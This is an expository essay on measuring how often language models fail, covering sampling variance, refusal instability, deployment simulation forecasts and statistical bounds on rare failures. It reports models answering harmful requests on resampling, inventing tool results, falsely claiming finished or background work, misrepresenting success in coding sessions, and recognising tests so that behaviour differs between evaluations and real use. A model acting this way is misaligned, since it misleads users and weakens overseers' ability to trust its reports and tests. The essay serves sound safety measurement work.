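Angell and colleagues did this counting for 313 harmful requests, none phrased to get around the models' training, and collected 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1 from each of five open models. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random draws per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The two figures were 1.0% and 27.1% for Phi-4, and 0.3% and 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B. So Llama's p(*x*) is above zero for most of these requests, although a single greedy run would suggest otherwise.

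In these percentages, a request with one harmful answer in 10,000 counts as much as one with 9,000. They show how widespread small failure probabilities are, but are a poor guide to the average failure rate.

### The fixed-seed objection

A sceptic can object that none of this is random, because a model run with a fixed seed on software without batch effects is a deterministic program. On this view, 1.8% describes the tester's ignorance of the seed, and the model has a fixed set of bugs like any other software.

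The description of the program is correct. Let *f*(*x*, *s*) be 1 if the model fails on prompt *x* with seed *s*, and 0 otherwise. If there are *N* possible seeds and the operator picks each equally often, then

p(*x*) = (1/*N*) Σₛ *f*(*x*, *s*)

which is Littlewood's probability of failure on demand with the seed as the input. Suppose the generator accepts 2³² seeds, or about 4.3 billion. A p(*x*) of 1.8% then means that about 77 million of them lead to a harmful answer. Sampling therefore adds one more input to Littlewood's account, but no new kind of randomness.

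But the frequency is as real as the failure rates of Littlewood's deterministic programs. Anyone can check the 1.8% by running the prompt with fresh seeds and counting the failures.

The operator decides how the software draws seeds, so p(*x*) carries over between sites with the same weights, decoding settings and serving software, unlike the shutdown program's failure rate at the two power plants.

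For one prompt, an operator could in principle treat the 77 million bad seeds as a design flaw and remove them by running every seed, listing the bad ones and skipping them. For answers of realistic length, however, the list would generally differ from prompt to prompt, and compiling each list would mean running the model billions of times. Checking each answer before sending it would take less computation.

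Random sampling gives language models one input whose frequencies the operator knows in advance. This is enough to make p(*x*) a meaningful number for any prompt that someone can write down, though it does not make language models a different sort of machine.

### From one prompt to many

A prompt here is an exact piece of text, and small changes to it can greatly change the probability of failure. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Phi-4's estimated chance of answering harmfully was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst of the 25 rewordings. The typical change was smaller, but shifts by factors of hundreds or thousands were not unusual. A precise p(*x*) for one wording may therefore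 be almost useless for predicting how the model will respond to the next user who asks the same question in different words.

Users send many prompts, some of them far more often than others. With *q*(*x*) again standing for the share of requests that consist of prompt *x*, the deployment rate is

*R* = Σₓ *q*(*x*) p(*x*)

or the average of p(*x*) over the input distribution. This is Littlewood's formula with p(*x*) in place of a fixed 0 or 1.

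The same average can come from very different patterns of failure, and variance helps to tell them apart. Score each answer 1 if it is a failure and 0 if it is not. For a randomly chosen request the variance of this score is *R*(1 − *R*), and a standard result called the law of total variance divides it into two parts:

*R*(1 − *R*) = average of p(*x*)(1 − p(*x*)) + variance of p(*x*)

The average of p(*x*)(1 − p(*x*)) is the variance within prompts, which comes from randomly sampling the output. It is zero if the verdict on each prompt never changes between samples. The variance of p(*x*) is the variance between prompts, and it is zero if all prompts have the same probability of failure.

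Consider three imaginary models that each fail on 1% of requests, where every prompt is equally common.

| Model | When it fails | Prompts with at least one failure in ten runs | Variance within prompts | Variance between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% of the time on every prompt | 9.6% | 0.0099 | 0 |
| B | Always on 1 prompt in 100, never on the others | 1% | 0 | 0.0099 |
| C | 10% of the time on 1 prompt in 10, never on the others | 6.5% | 0.0090 | 0.0009 |

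A tester who runs each of 10,000 fresh prompts once will see about 100 failures from any of these models, and the count will vary by the same amount from test to test. No statistical method can tell the models apart from such data, but running each prompt ten times reveals the difference. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of standard tests of AI agents, which usually report one success rate from one run of each task.

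This difference affects how much it helps to sample again. If a user gets a bad answer and retries, the second answer is bad 1% of the time with model A, 10% of the time with model C and every time with model B. Running each prompt three times and taking the majority verdict would cut the failure rate to about 0.03% for A and 0.28% for C, but leave it at 1% for B.

Model B is easier to repair. An engineer who sees it fail can rerun the prompt, get the same failure and study what is unusual about the prompt, much as investigators could trace the wiring behind the relief valve's lights. When model A fails, the prompt has no unusual feature to find. Leveson's advice to fix a flaw instead of measuring it therefore suits model B best, and measurement is most informative for model A.

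The difference between models A and B also bears on the fixed-seed objection. Suppose the operator of model A uses one seed for every request, on software free of batch effects, and the bad seeds differ from prompt to prompt. About 1% of prompts will then always fail and the rest never will, as with model B. The failure rate across many prompts stays the same, but retrying a failed prompt no longer helps.

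### What greedy decoding removes

In the simplified case where each prompt has only two possible answers, greedy decoding always gives the more probable one. It would therefore remove none of model B's failures but all of those of models A and C, which give the good answer with a probability of at least 90% on every prompt. Greedy decoding can also raise the failure rate. A model that fails 60% of the time on 1 prompt in 60 also has a failure rate of 1%, but under greedy decoding it would fail on all of those prompts, for a rate of 1.7%.

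Measurements suggest that greedy decoding (temperature zero) removes only a minority of failures. Broadwater ran a small Gemma model repeatedly on safety and security prompts, and it failed on about 7.6% of runs at temperature 1, 6.8% at temperature 0.7 and 5.5% at temperature zero. The failure rate under greedy decoding was therefore nearly three quarters of the rate at temperature 1, although the failures were not necessarily on the same prompts.

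In a second experiment with four models, the failure rates of three stayed roughly the same at temperatures from zero to 0.8. The fourth, GPT-OSS 20B, failed less often as the temperature rose, from about 8% to about 3%. Most of its failures at temperature zero were gibberish, which Broadwater counted as failure along with harmful answers. With a narrower definition of failure, the effect of temperature might have looked different.

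### Refusals that change from run to run

Larsen tested how often models change their decision on harmful requests. The study used 876 requests from two public collections and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request under 20 settings, one for every combination of four temperatures and five seeds, which gave 70,080 responses in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

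| Model | Requests whose label changed across all 20 settings | Across five seeds, greedy decoding | Across five seeds, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

The study's headline result is the range across all 20 settings, from 18% to 28%. These figures mix the effect of the draw with the effect of temperature, and each temperature has its own p(*x*). The columns for a single temperature show more directly how much the draw matters.

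Under greedy decoding the seed should make no difference, so the changes in that column need another explanation, such as batch effects or inconsistent labels from the judge. Llama returned exactly the same text in all five greedy runs for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. Among the 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5's five greedy answers were identical, the judge gave mixed labels to nine. At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 greedy changes therefore came from the judge alone, and there were probably more among the answers whose text differed slightly. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels to only one of the 643 requests with identical answers.

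Using three labels also inflates the count, because it includes changes from refusal to partial help, which are less serious than changes from refusal to full compliance. On average across the four models, 24.9% of requests changed label over the 20 settings. This falls to 17.8% if partial help counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal.

Five seeds, however, miss many prompts with a small p(*x*). If a model complies with a request 1% of the time, the chance that five runs will include both verdicts is 4.9%. At 10% it is 41%, and at 50% it is 94%. This probably partly explains why Angell and colleagues, with 10,000 runs, found at least one harmful answer to so many more requests, although their requests and judge were also different.

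The changes were concentrated in borderline requests. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 about copyrighted text were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. In every model, labels tended to be less stable for requests that drew more compliance. The pattern resembles model C more than model A, since the risk from the draw falls mostly on certain prompts and is slight or absent on many others.

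Larsen did not split the variance, but the published figures allow a rough upper limit on the part within prompts. If anything other than a refusal counts as a failure, the variance on any one prompt, p(*x*)(1 − p(*x*)), cannot exceed the share of answers that go against the majority verdict. At temperature 1 that share averaged at most 3.6% for Gemma and 7.4% for Llama. Overall, Gemma refused 78.5% of the time and Llama 79.3%, so their total variances were about 0.169 and 0.164. Variation within prompts therefore made up at most about 21% of the total for Gemma and 45% for Llama. The limit is also about 45% for Qwen 2.5. For Qwen 3, which refused more often, it is 79%, which is too loose to be much use. These limits are approximate because the refusal rates are averages over all four temperatures, but more than half of the variance seems to lie between prompts for three of the four models.

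### Right and wrong answers

Wang measured the same split on tests of mathematics and programming, where a failure is a wrong answer. Wang calls the variation within prompts prediction noise and the variation between them data noise, because the latter depends on which questions are in the test. Prediction noise usually exceeds data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. When Wang used SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, to compare two versions of a model from different points in training, the ratio was about one sixth. Variance is the square of standard error, so data noise contributed less than a quarter as much variance as prediction noise in the first case and about 1/36 as much in the second.

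These figures describe the difference between two models that answer the same questions. If a question is hard for both models, its difficulty largely cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, but the random variation from sampling remains because each model's answers are sampled separately. This comparison suits a developer who wants to know which model is better, but it greatly understates how much a single model's failures depend on the question rather than on chance.

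For a single model, Wang's theory splits the variance more evenly. Wang assumes that success rates on individual questions follow a Beta(*r*, 1 − *r*) distribution, where *r* is the model's average success rate, so most questions have success rates near 0 or 1, with few in between. The average of p(*x*)(1 − p(*x*)) is then *r*(1 − *r*)/2, half of the total variance. Under this assumption, a model with a 1% failure rate would fail at least once in ten runs on about 2.9% of prompts, between model B's 1% and model C's 6.5%.

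The curve fits Wang's data well, but Wang fitted it to groups of models with similar accuracy. Pooling their answers hides some questions that one model always gets wrong and another always gets right, so the questions probably account for a larger share of the split for a single model. The more accurate models also had a larger share of questions that they almost always or almost never answered correctly, which makes them more like model B.

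Changing the temperature shifts variance between data noise and prediction noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, data noise was larger at temperature 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, while their total hardly changed. The formula gives this result if temperature doesn't change the average score *R*, because the total depends only on *R*. Lowering the temperature may therefore make failures more predictable without making them less frequent.

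### How much lies in the draw, and in which models

The share of the variance in failure that comes from the draw depends on the task, the model and the temperature, but at ordinary temperatures it is roughly half or less. It is half for right and wrong answers on Wang's curve, and less than half for refusals in three of the four models in Larsen's figures. The rest comes from which prompt the model receives, so drawing again will not remove it.

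The evidence on refusals comes from small models. Larsen warns that commercial models and those with 70 billion parameters or more may behave differently, and studies of larger models on other tasks suggest that the split does not move in one direction as models improve. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran at least 30 samples per question on several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, to measure the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between runs. Using squared error, this share would be 99% for model A, 90% for model C and zero for model B.

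The share rose when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. For two of the tests, Hägele and colleagues also varied the worked examples in the prompt between runs, so some of the inconsistency in those results comes from changes in the prompt rather than from random sampling.

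Rabanser and colleagues found a similar pattern in agents. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They scored consistency as the average of (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of successful runs on a task. The score is 1 if a model always succeeds or always fails on each task, and falls as variance within tasks rises. Even recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were only modestly consistent, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. The team set the temperature to zero where it could, but reasoning models do not have that setting, so the results for those models include ordinary sampling as well as batch effects.

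Neither study counted refusals of harmful requests. A larger model might refuse clear-cut requests every time but change its verdict on borderline ones from run to run, or it might give the same wrong verdict in every run. Neither Larsen's data nor a single run per prompt on the larger model is enough to distinguish these possibilities.

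## Failure rates in real use, and what happens when use changes

A company that runs a language model is responsible for the model's responses to every prompt its users send, and it cannot list those prompts in advance. It needs the deployment rate, which is the average of p(*x*) over the input distribution. Random sampling gives each prompt a stable p(*x*), but it doesn't affect which prompts arrive. That depends on who uses the model, what they want and when they ask.

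### One model, many correct rates

A chatbot might invent a source in 3 of every 1,000 answers across all its users. Students ask for sources more often, so their rate might be 8 in 1,000. In a week when many universities are closed, the rate across all users might fall to 2 in 1,000. A student who sends a question that week belongs to all three groups. Each rate is correct, and nothing in the model's weights singles out one of them as the real failure rate.

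Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The non-smoking philosophy professor who wonders about living to 80 has the same difficulty. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects not only the definition of probability as frequency but also versions of the other main interpretations, including those based on chance and on degrees of belief. Part of Hájek's remedy is to treat every probability as conditional. The chatbot then has no single probability of inventing a source, only a probability given that the user is a student, or given that it is this week. The three rates no longer conflict, because each is conditional on something different, but someone making a decision must still choose which one to use.

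For a language model, the decision being made often determines which class of uses the failure rate should cover. A university buying licences needs the rate among students. An engineer checking whether yesterday's update broke something needs this week's rate and last week's. A regulator setting a numeric limit has to specify the class in the rule, because otherwise a developer could meet the limit by measuring the chatbot during the holidays.

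Language models also have an advantage over professors here. A person's narrowest group contains only that person, who lives once, but a request's narrowest group is its exact prompt, which a tester can run 10,000 times. Anyone who knows the prompt can use p(*x*) and ignore the rate among students. Group rates matter to people who don't yet know the prompts, such as a developer deciding whether to release a model. Roth and Tolbert argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* that statistical tools cannot settle the right probability for one individual case, but that the problem is milder for someone making predictions about many cases at once, as this developer is.

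### When the mix of requests changes

Suppose another chatbot invents a case in 20% of its answers to requests for court cases that support a legal argument. These requests make up 0.1% of its traffic, so they contribute 0.2 × 0.1% = 0.02% to the deployment rate. Then a legal publisher adds the chatbot to its website, and these requests grow to 5% of traffic. They now contribute 0.2 × 5% = 1%, fifty times as much, although the model hasn't changed.

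If all other requests fail 0.1% of the time, the overall failure rate has risen from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Users who never ask for court cases notice no change, because their failure rate is still 0.1%. An engineer who reran last month's test prompts would find no change either.

A deployment rate can therefore move for two reasons, and a little algebra separates them. Let *q* and p stand for the old mix of requests and the old failure probabilities, and *q*′ and p′ for the new ones. The change in the rate is

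*R*′ − *R* = Σₓ *q*′(*x*)[p′(*x*) − p(*x*)] + Σₓ [*q*′(*x*) − *q*(*x*)] p(*x*)

The first sum is the effect of changing the model, and the second is the effect of changing its use. In the court-case example, the first sum is zero.

The second sum cannot be larger than the share of traffic that has moved from some prompts to others, because no prompt can fail more than 100% of the time. In the example, 4.9% of traffic moved, so the rate could have risen by at most 4.9 percentage points. This limit is useful for common failures but almost worthless for rare ones. A failure that occurs in 5 out of 100,000 answers could become a thousand times more frequent if 5% of traffic moved to prompts that always produce it.

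A company that had kept a separate failure rate for each type of request could have predicted the rise if it knew that the publisher's users would make up about 5% of traffic. But this works only for types of request that the company has already tested. If nobody had ever asked the chatbot for court cases, the company would not have had the 20% failure rate it needed for the calculation.

### Replaying old conversations through a new model

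Before releasing a model, its developer can only estimate how often it will fail in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) test a method they call deployment simulation. They pick user messages at random from real conversations with the model currently in service and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and a language model grader checks it for each kind of failure. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast rate for that failure. After the release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the observed rates with the forecasts.

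The forecast combines the old mix of requests with the new model's failure probabilities. This partly answers Leveson's complaint that old records provide little information about a new design. A valve manufacturer cannot put a new valve through the old valve's years of service before selling it. Williams and colleagues can do something close to that with a new model, because they take only the requests from the old record and get the failures from the new model.

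The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four successive models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). It tracked 20 categories of failure. These included forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and deception, such as inventing the results of a web search or falsely telling the user that work is continuing in the background.

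The rates come from only part of ChatGPT's use. The team included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and requests that other companies' software sends to the model directly. A bank that uses GPT-5.4 through its own software is in a different reference class, so these rates may not apply to it.

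The team publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4, which prevented it from adjusting them after seeing the outcomes. It filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main results use the revised forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

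### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and actual rates across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically lead to a forecast of about 7 or 15.

Williams and colleagues also checked whether they had predicted the direction of change. They mainly compared their simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate for a forbidden-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave the right direction 12 times (92%) and the difficult prompts 7 times (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where those prompts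 produced no failures from any version and so could not show a change.

A developer cannot know before release which rates will change by that much, so the 92% overstates how reliable a forecast is at that point. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, forecasts from the simulation were right 20 times and those from the difficult prompts 16 times.

A harder baseline to beat was the assumption that failure rates stay the same from one model to the next. The simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates more closely than GPT-5.2's rates did in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no more accurate on average. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. The table gives some of the rates, in failures per 100,000 replies.

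| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

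The method's best result is in the first row. False statements about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. The worst result is in the last row, for a behaviour the team calls calculator hacking. The team forecast that it would nearly disappear, but it tripled, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

The correlation of 0.91 is best judged against the old rates, because some failures are a hundred times more common than others in every version of the model, and almost any sensible forecast will therefore correlate well with the outcome. On the published figures for GPT-5.4, the logarithmic correlation with the actual rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old rates. Both have a median error of a factor of about 1.5, and the old rates' worst error is a factor of about 5.

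These errors matter when someone enforces a numeric limit. Suppose the limit is 100 failures per 100,000 replies. If the forecast is 80, a typical error means the true rate could be anywhere between about 53 and 120. To allow for an error as large as the one for calculator hacking, a developer would need a forecast below 5.

The simulation can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody was looking for, which the old rates cannot do. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated replies would have exposed it before the release. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, which need other techniques.

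All of these figures are rates per reply, and a different unit gives a different rate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found serious misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. GPT-5.4 claimed to have completed unfinished work in about 0.26% of its ChatGPT replies. If each reply in a session carried that risk independently, a session of eight replies would contain at least one such claim about 2% of the time. The match with Zhang's figure is a coincidence, since the models, users and definitions all differ, but the calculation shows that the choice of unit alone can produce an eightfold gap.

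### Where the errors came from

Chance explains little of the error. A rate of 35.2 per 100,000 in a sample of 700,000 conversations is about 250 cases, and a count of that size typically varies by about 6% by chance. The rest of the error may have arisen because users sent GPT-5.4 different requests than they sent GPT-5.2, or because the simulation ran the model under different conditions from the real service.

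Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. In this test both the model and the inputs are right, so any gap between the simulated and real rates comes from the test environment. If *F* is the original forecast, *S* is the rate in this second simulation and *R*′ is the real rate, then

*F* / *R*′ = (*F* / *S*) × (*S* / *R*′)

where the first factor is the error from changed inputs and the second is the error from the environment. The two can cancel. If old conversations double the estimate and an unfaithful environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right for the wrong reasons.

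The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference in software, because it had generated the simulated replies with a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT's users. It has since corrected this.

A harder problem is that tools depend on the outside world. A web search gives different results a month later, and a file that an agent edited in March may no longer exist. Letting an untested model act on live systems would be realistic but could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. So for coding agents, the team had another language model simulate the tools. They gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and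 read-only access to network services.

The team tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to agents. A judge model compared a real continuation with a simulated one and picked the one it rated as real. Without the extra information, the judge picked the simulation 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones, which the judge's results alone could not establish.

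In September 2026 OpenAI reported a similar simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many warnings of more serious misbehaviour as another OpenAI model, Sol. Comparing two models requires a less accurate simulation than estimating an absolute failure rate. If the simulation misses a third of each model's failures, the ratio between them stays the same.

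### Drift while the model stays the same

Changed inputs caused some error here, but not much. Williams and colleagues tracked the weekly rate of each category of failure during the months when a single model was in service. For the typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed when a new model replaced it. For the categories that varied most, replacing the model made the bigger difference.

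Not all of this drift came from users, because OpenAI also changed its standing instructions to the models during these periods. Some of it may also be noise. The sample for GPT-5.2 contained about 200,000 conversations over seven and a half weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week if they were evenly spread. A failure that occurs 5 times in 100,000 would turn up once or twice a week, so its observed weekly rate could double or fall to zero by chance.

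Still, the result is a reason against reporting a single, fixed failure rate for a model. The team had drawn its old conversations from a wide span of time, hoping to average out seasonal effects, but later concluded that the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

Records of conversations become less useful for forecasting failure rates as they age. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, contributed by users who agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts from WildChat differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When the team used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right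 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

That is a respectable result for requests two or three years old, and it matters to outsiders, who cannot see OpenAI's private data. But accuracy varies widely between kinds of failure. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran a similar test on five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found a correlation of 0.65, with 95% of forecasts within a factor of about 11. On one of their measures, errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories they identified as most dependent on tools and long tasks, such as false claims of completed work, than in the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contained no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. People in 2023 seldom asked chatbots to carry out tasks with dozens of steps, so their conversations contain few of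 the situations in which such tasks go wrong.

### Tests as an unusual input distribution

Developers more often measure failures with prompts written for the purpose. These prompts also form an input distribution, but no group of users produces it, and models can often distinguish them from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations as tests or real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of conventional tests as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations, many of which involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated conversations.

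References to being tested for good behaviour also appeared far more often in GPT-5.2's written reasoning during tests than in real use. They appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of conversations in two groups of tests designed to provoke misconduct.

Tests can overstate the failure rate in real use, even though one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared tests and real use for agents that meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models they studied handled these situations worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gap between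 tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

A test result of this kind may be an accurate failure rate for test-like prompts, which users rarely send. Applying that rate to other prompts is a mistake, like using the second power plant's figures for the first. Replaying real conversations avoids most of this problem for now. But the figures on recognition come from GPT-5.2, and newer models may notice smaller differences between tests and real use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

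### When the past is a good guide

Leveson's premise about changing conditions was too pessimistic for ordinary ChatGPT conversations over a few months. Using GPT-5.2's failure rates as predictions for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in the typical category. Old conversations were nearly as good a source of test inputs as new ones.

Three things made this case easy. ChatGPT has so many users that no single customer can change the mix much, whereas a model that serves one hospital could see its traffic change on the day a new department starts using it. The two models did the same job in the same product. The forecast had to hold for only a few weeks, since the team measured the outcome between 7 and 21 days after the release, while a safety case for a nuclear plant has to hold for decades. Williams and colleagues accept that their results are no evidence that forecasts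 would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do. They list new tools, new applications, world events and seasonal habits among the things that could make old conversations misleading.

The premise is better supported when the model gains new freedom. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work alone for long periods behaved in unwanted ways that the company's earlier tests had not captured, and that the company paused internal use of the model. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, expects some failures to appear only when models are exposed to the full range of real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore presents deployment simulation as one of several methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring during use and deliberate attempts to provoke misconduct.

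Agents also make it harder to separate a change of model from a change of use. In a chat, the user writes most of the new text in each prompt, whereas an agent produces much of its own input. A more persistent agent will continue past the point where its predecessor stopped, and so will reach situations that do not occur in the predecessor's records. Changing the model therefore changes *q* as well as *p*, even if every user sends the same requests as before. Simulated tools let the new agent continue past that point, but the simulator then has no original results to copy and must generate more of what the agent sees. Williams and colleagues note that the original conversation is less useful to the simulator when the new model takes a substantially different path.

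## Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some failures are so harmful that even one in a million answers would be too many. A tester who looks for such a failure usually finds none, and must then work out how common it could still be.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a tester draws *n* requests independently from the mix that a model will meet in use, runs each one once and sees no failures. If the deployment rate is *R*, the probability of this result is (1 − *R*)ⁿ. The tester can reject any value of *R* that would have made a clean test very unlikely, and the usual cut-off is 5%. Setting (1 − *R*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

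*n* ln(1 − *R*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *R* is small, ln(1 − *R*) is almost exactly −*R*, so the highest rate the tester cannot reject is about 3/*n*. This approximation is slightly too high when *n* is small. For example, *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checks an automatic evaluation procedure for false positives and reports none among 20 components. The exact upper limit on the false positive rate is then 13.9%, while 3/*n* gives 15%.

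A million clean conversations therefore still allow a rate of 3 failures per million, or about 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. To lower the limit to one in a billion, a tester would need three billion clean conversations. That is more than two thousand times as many as OpenAI used for deployment simulation, and the company does not expect that method to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

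The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/*n*, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one failure. The tester's confidence that the rate is below 3/*n* should also depend on what they had reason to believe beforehand.

The bound holds whether failures are spread evenly over all prompts or concentrated in a few, but it requires independent trials. If a tester runs each of 1,000 prompts 1,000 times and sees no failures, but failure depends only on the prompt, the million answers count as only 1,000 independent trials. The bound is then 0.3% instead of 0.0003%. If the judge detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

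### Meaningful numbers that testing cannot confirm

Engineers met this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement that critical systems on airliners suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They ask what an observer should expect after a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, if the observer had no earlier opinion about its failure rate. Under one common way of representing such ignorance, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

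*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing. By the same formula, after a million clean requests, the chance that the next billion will all be clean is about 0.1%.

An observer who starts with good reasons to trust the program can do better, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini show that to conclude from only a thousand hours of testing that a program's typical time to failure is a million hours, an observer must more or less believe it before testing begins. A developer's record gives weak support for such a belief. If eight earlier products all met their target, and the observer began with no opinion about the developer's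 methods, the probability that the ninth will meet it is only 90%, even assuming that it is like the others.

Fixing each failure as it appears also brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. By the 40th failure of one command and control system, engineers had tested it for 22 times its average time between failures at that point. By the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to 70.

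The requirement is still meaningful, because it refers to a definite frequency of failure. Littlewood and Strigini note that one failure per billion hours gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An airline or regulator can decide whether to accept that risk, but nobody can find out before the aircraft fly whether a design meets the requirement.

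Unlike an aircraft, a popular language model is used so often that its operator could confirm a very low failure rate within days. A service that handles a billion requests a day collects three billion trials in three days. But the operator would have to expose the public to the risk first, and check every answer with a judge that almost never misses a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the larger system so that it does not need extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidelines at the time told analysts never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 representative demands without a failure would support that figure. A developer who cannot rely on other safeguards must use methods beyond failure-free testing, and each of them adds an assumption.

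### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

One acceptable answer doesn't show how likely the model was to fail on a prompt. If the model refused, the prompt's failure probability, p(*x*), could still be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this probability for each test prompt and use the highest values to forecast failures over many more prompts.

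They forecast three measures of risk for a deployment of *n* prompts:

- The worst-query risk is the highest p(*x*) among the *n* prompts.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose p(*x*) exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once, or 1 − Πᵢ(1 − p(*x*ᵢ)).

These measures can differ greatly. If each of 100,000 prompts has a p(*x*) of 1 in 100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.001% and no prompt exceeds the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one prompt has a p(*x*) of 90% and the others never fail, the worst-query risk and the aggregate risk are both 90%.

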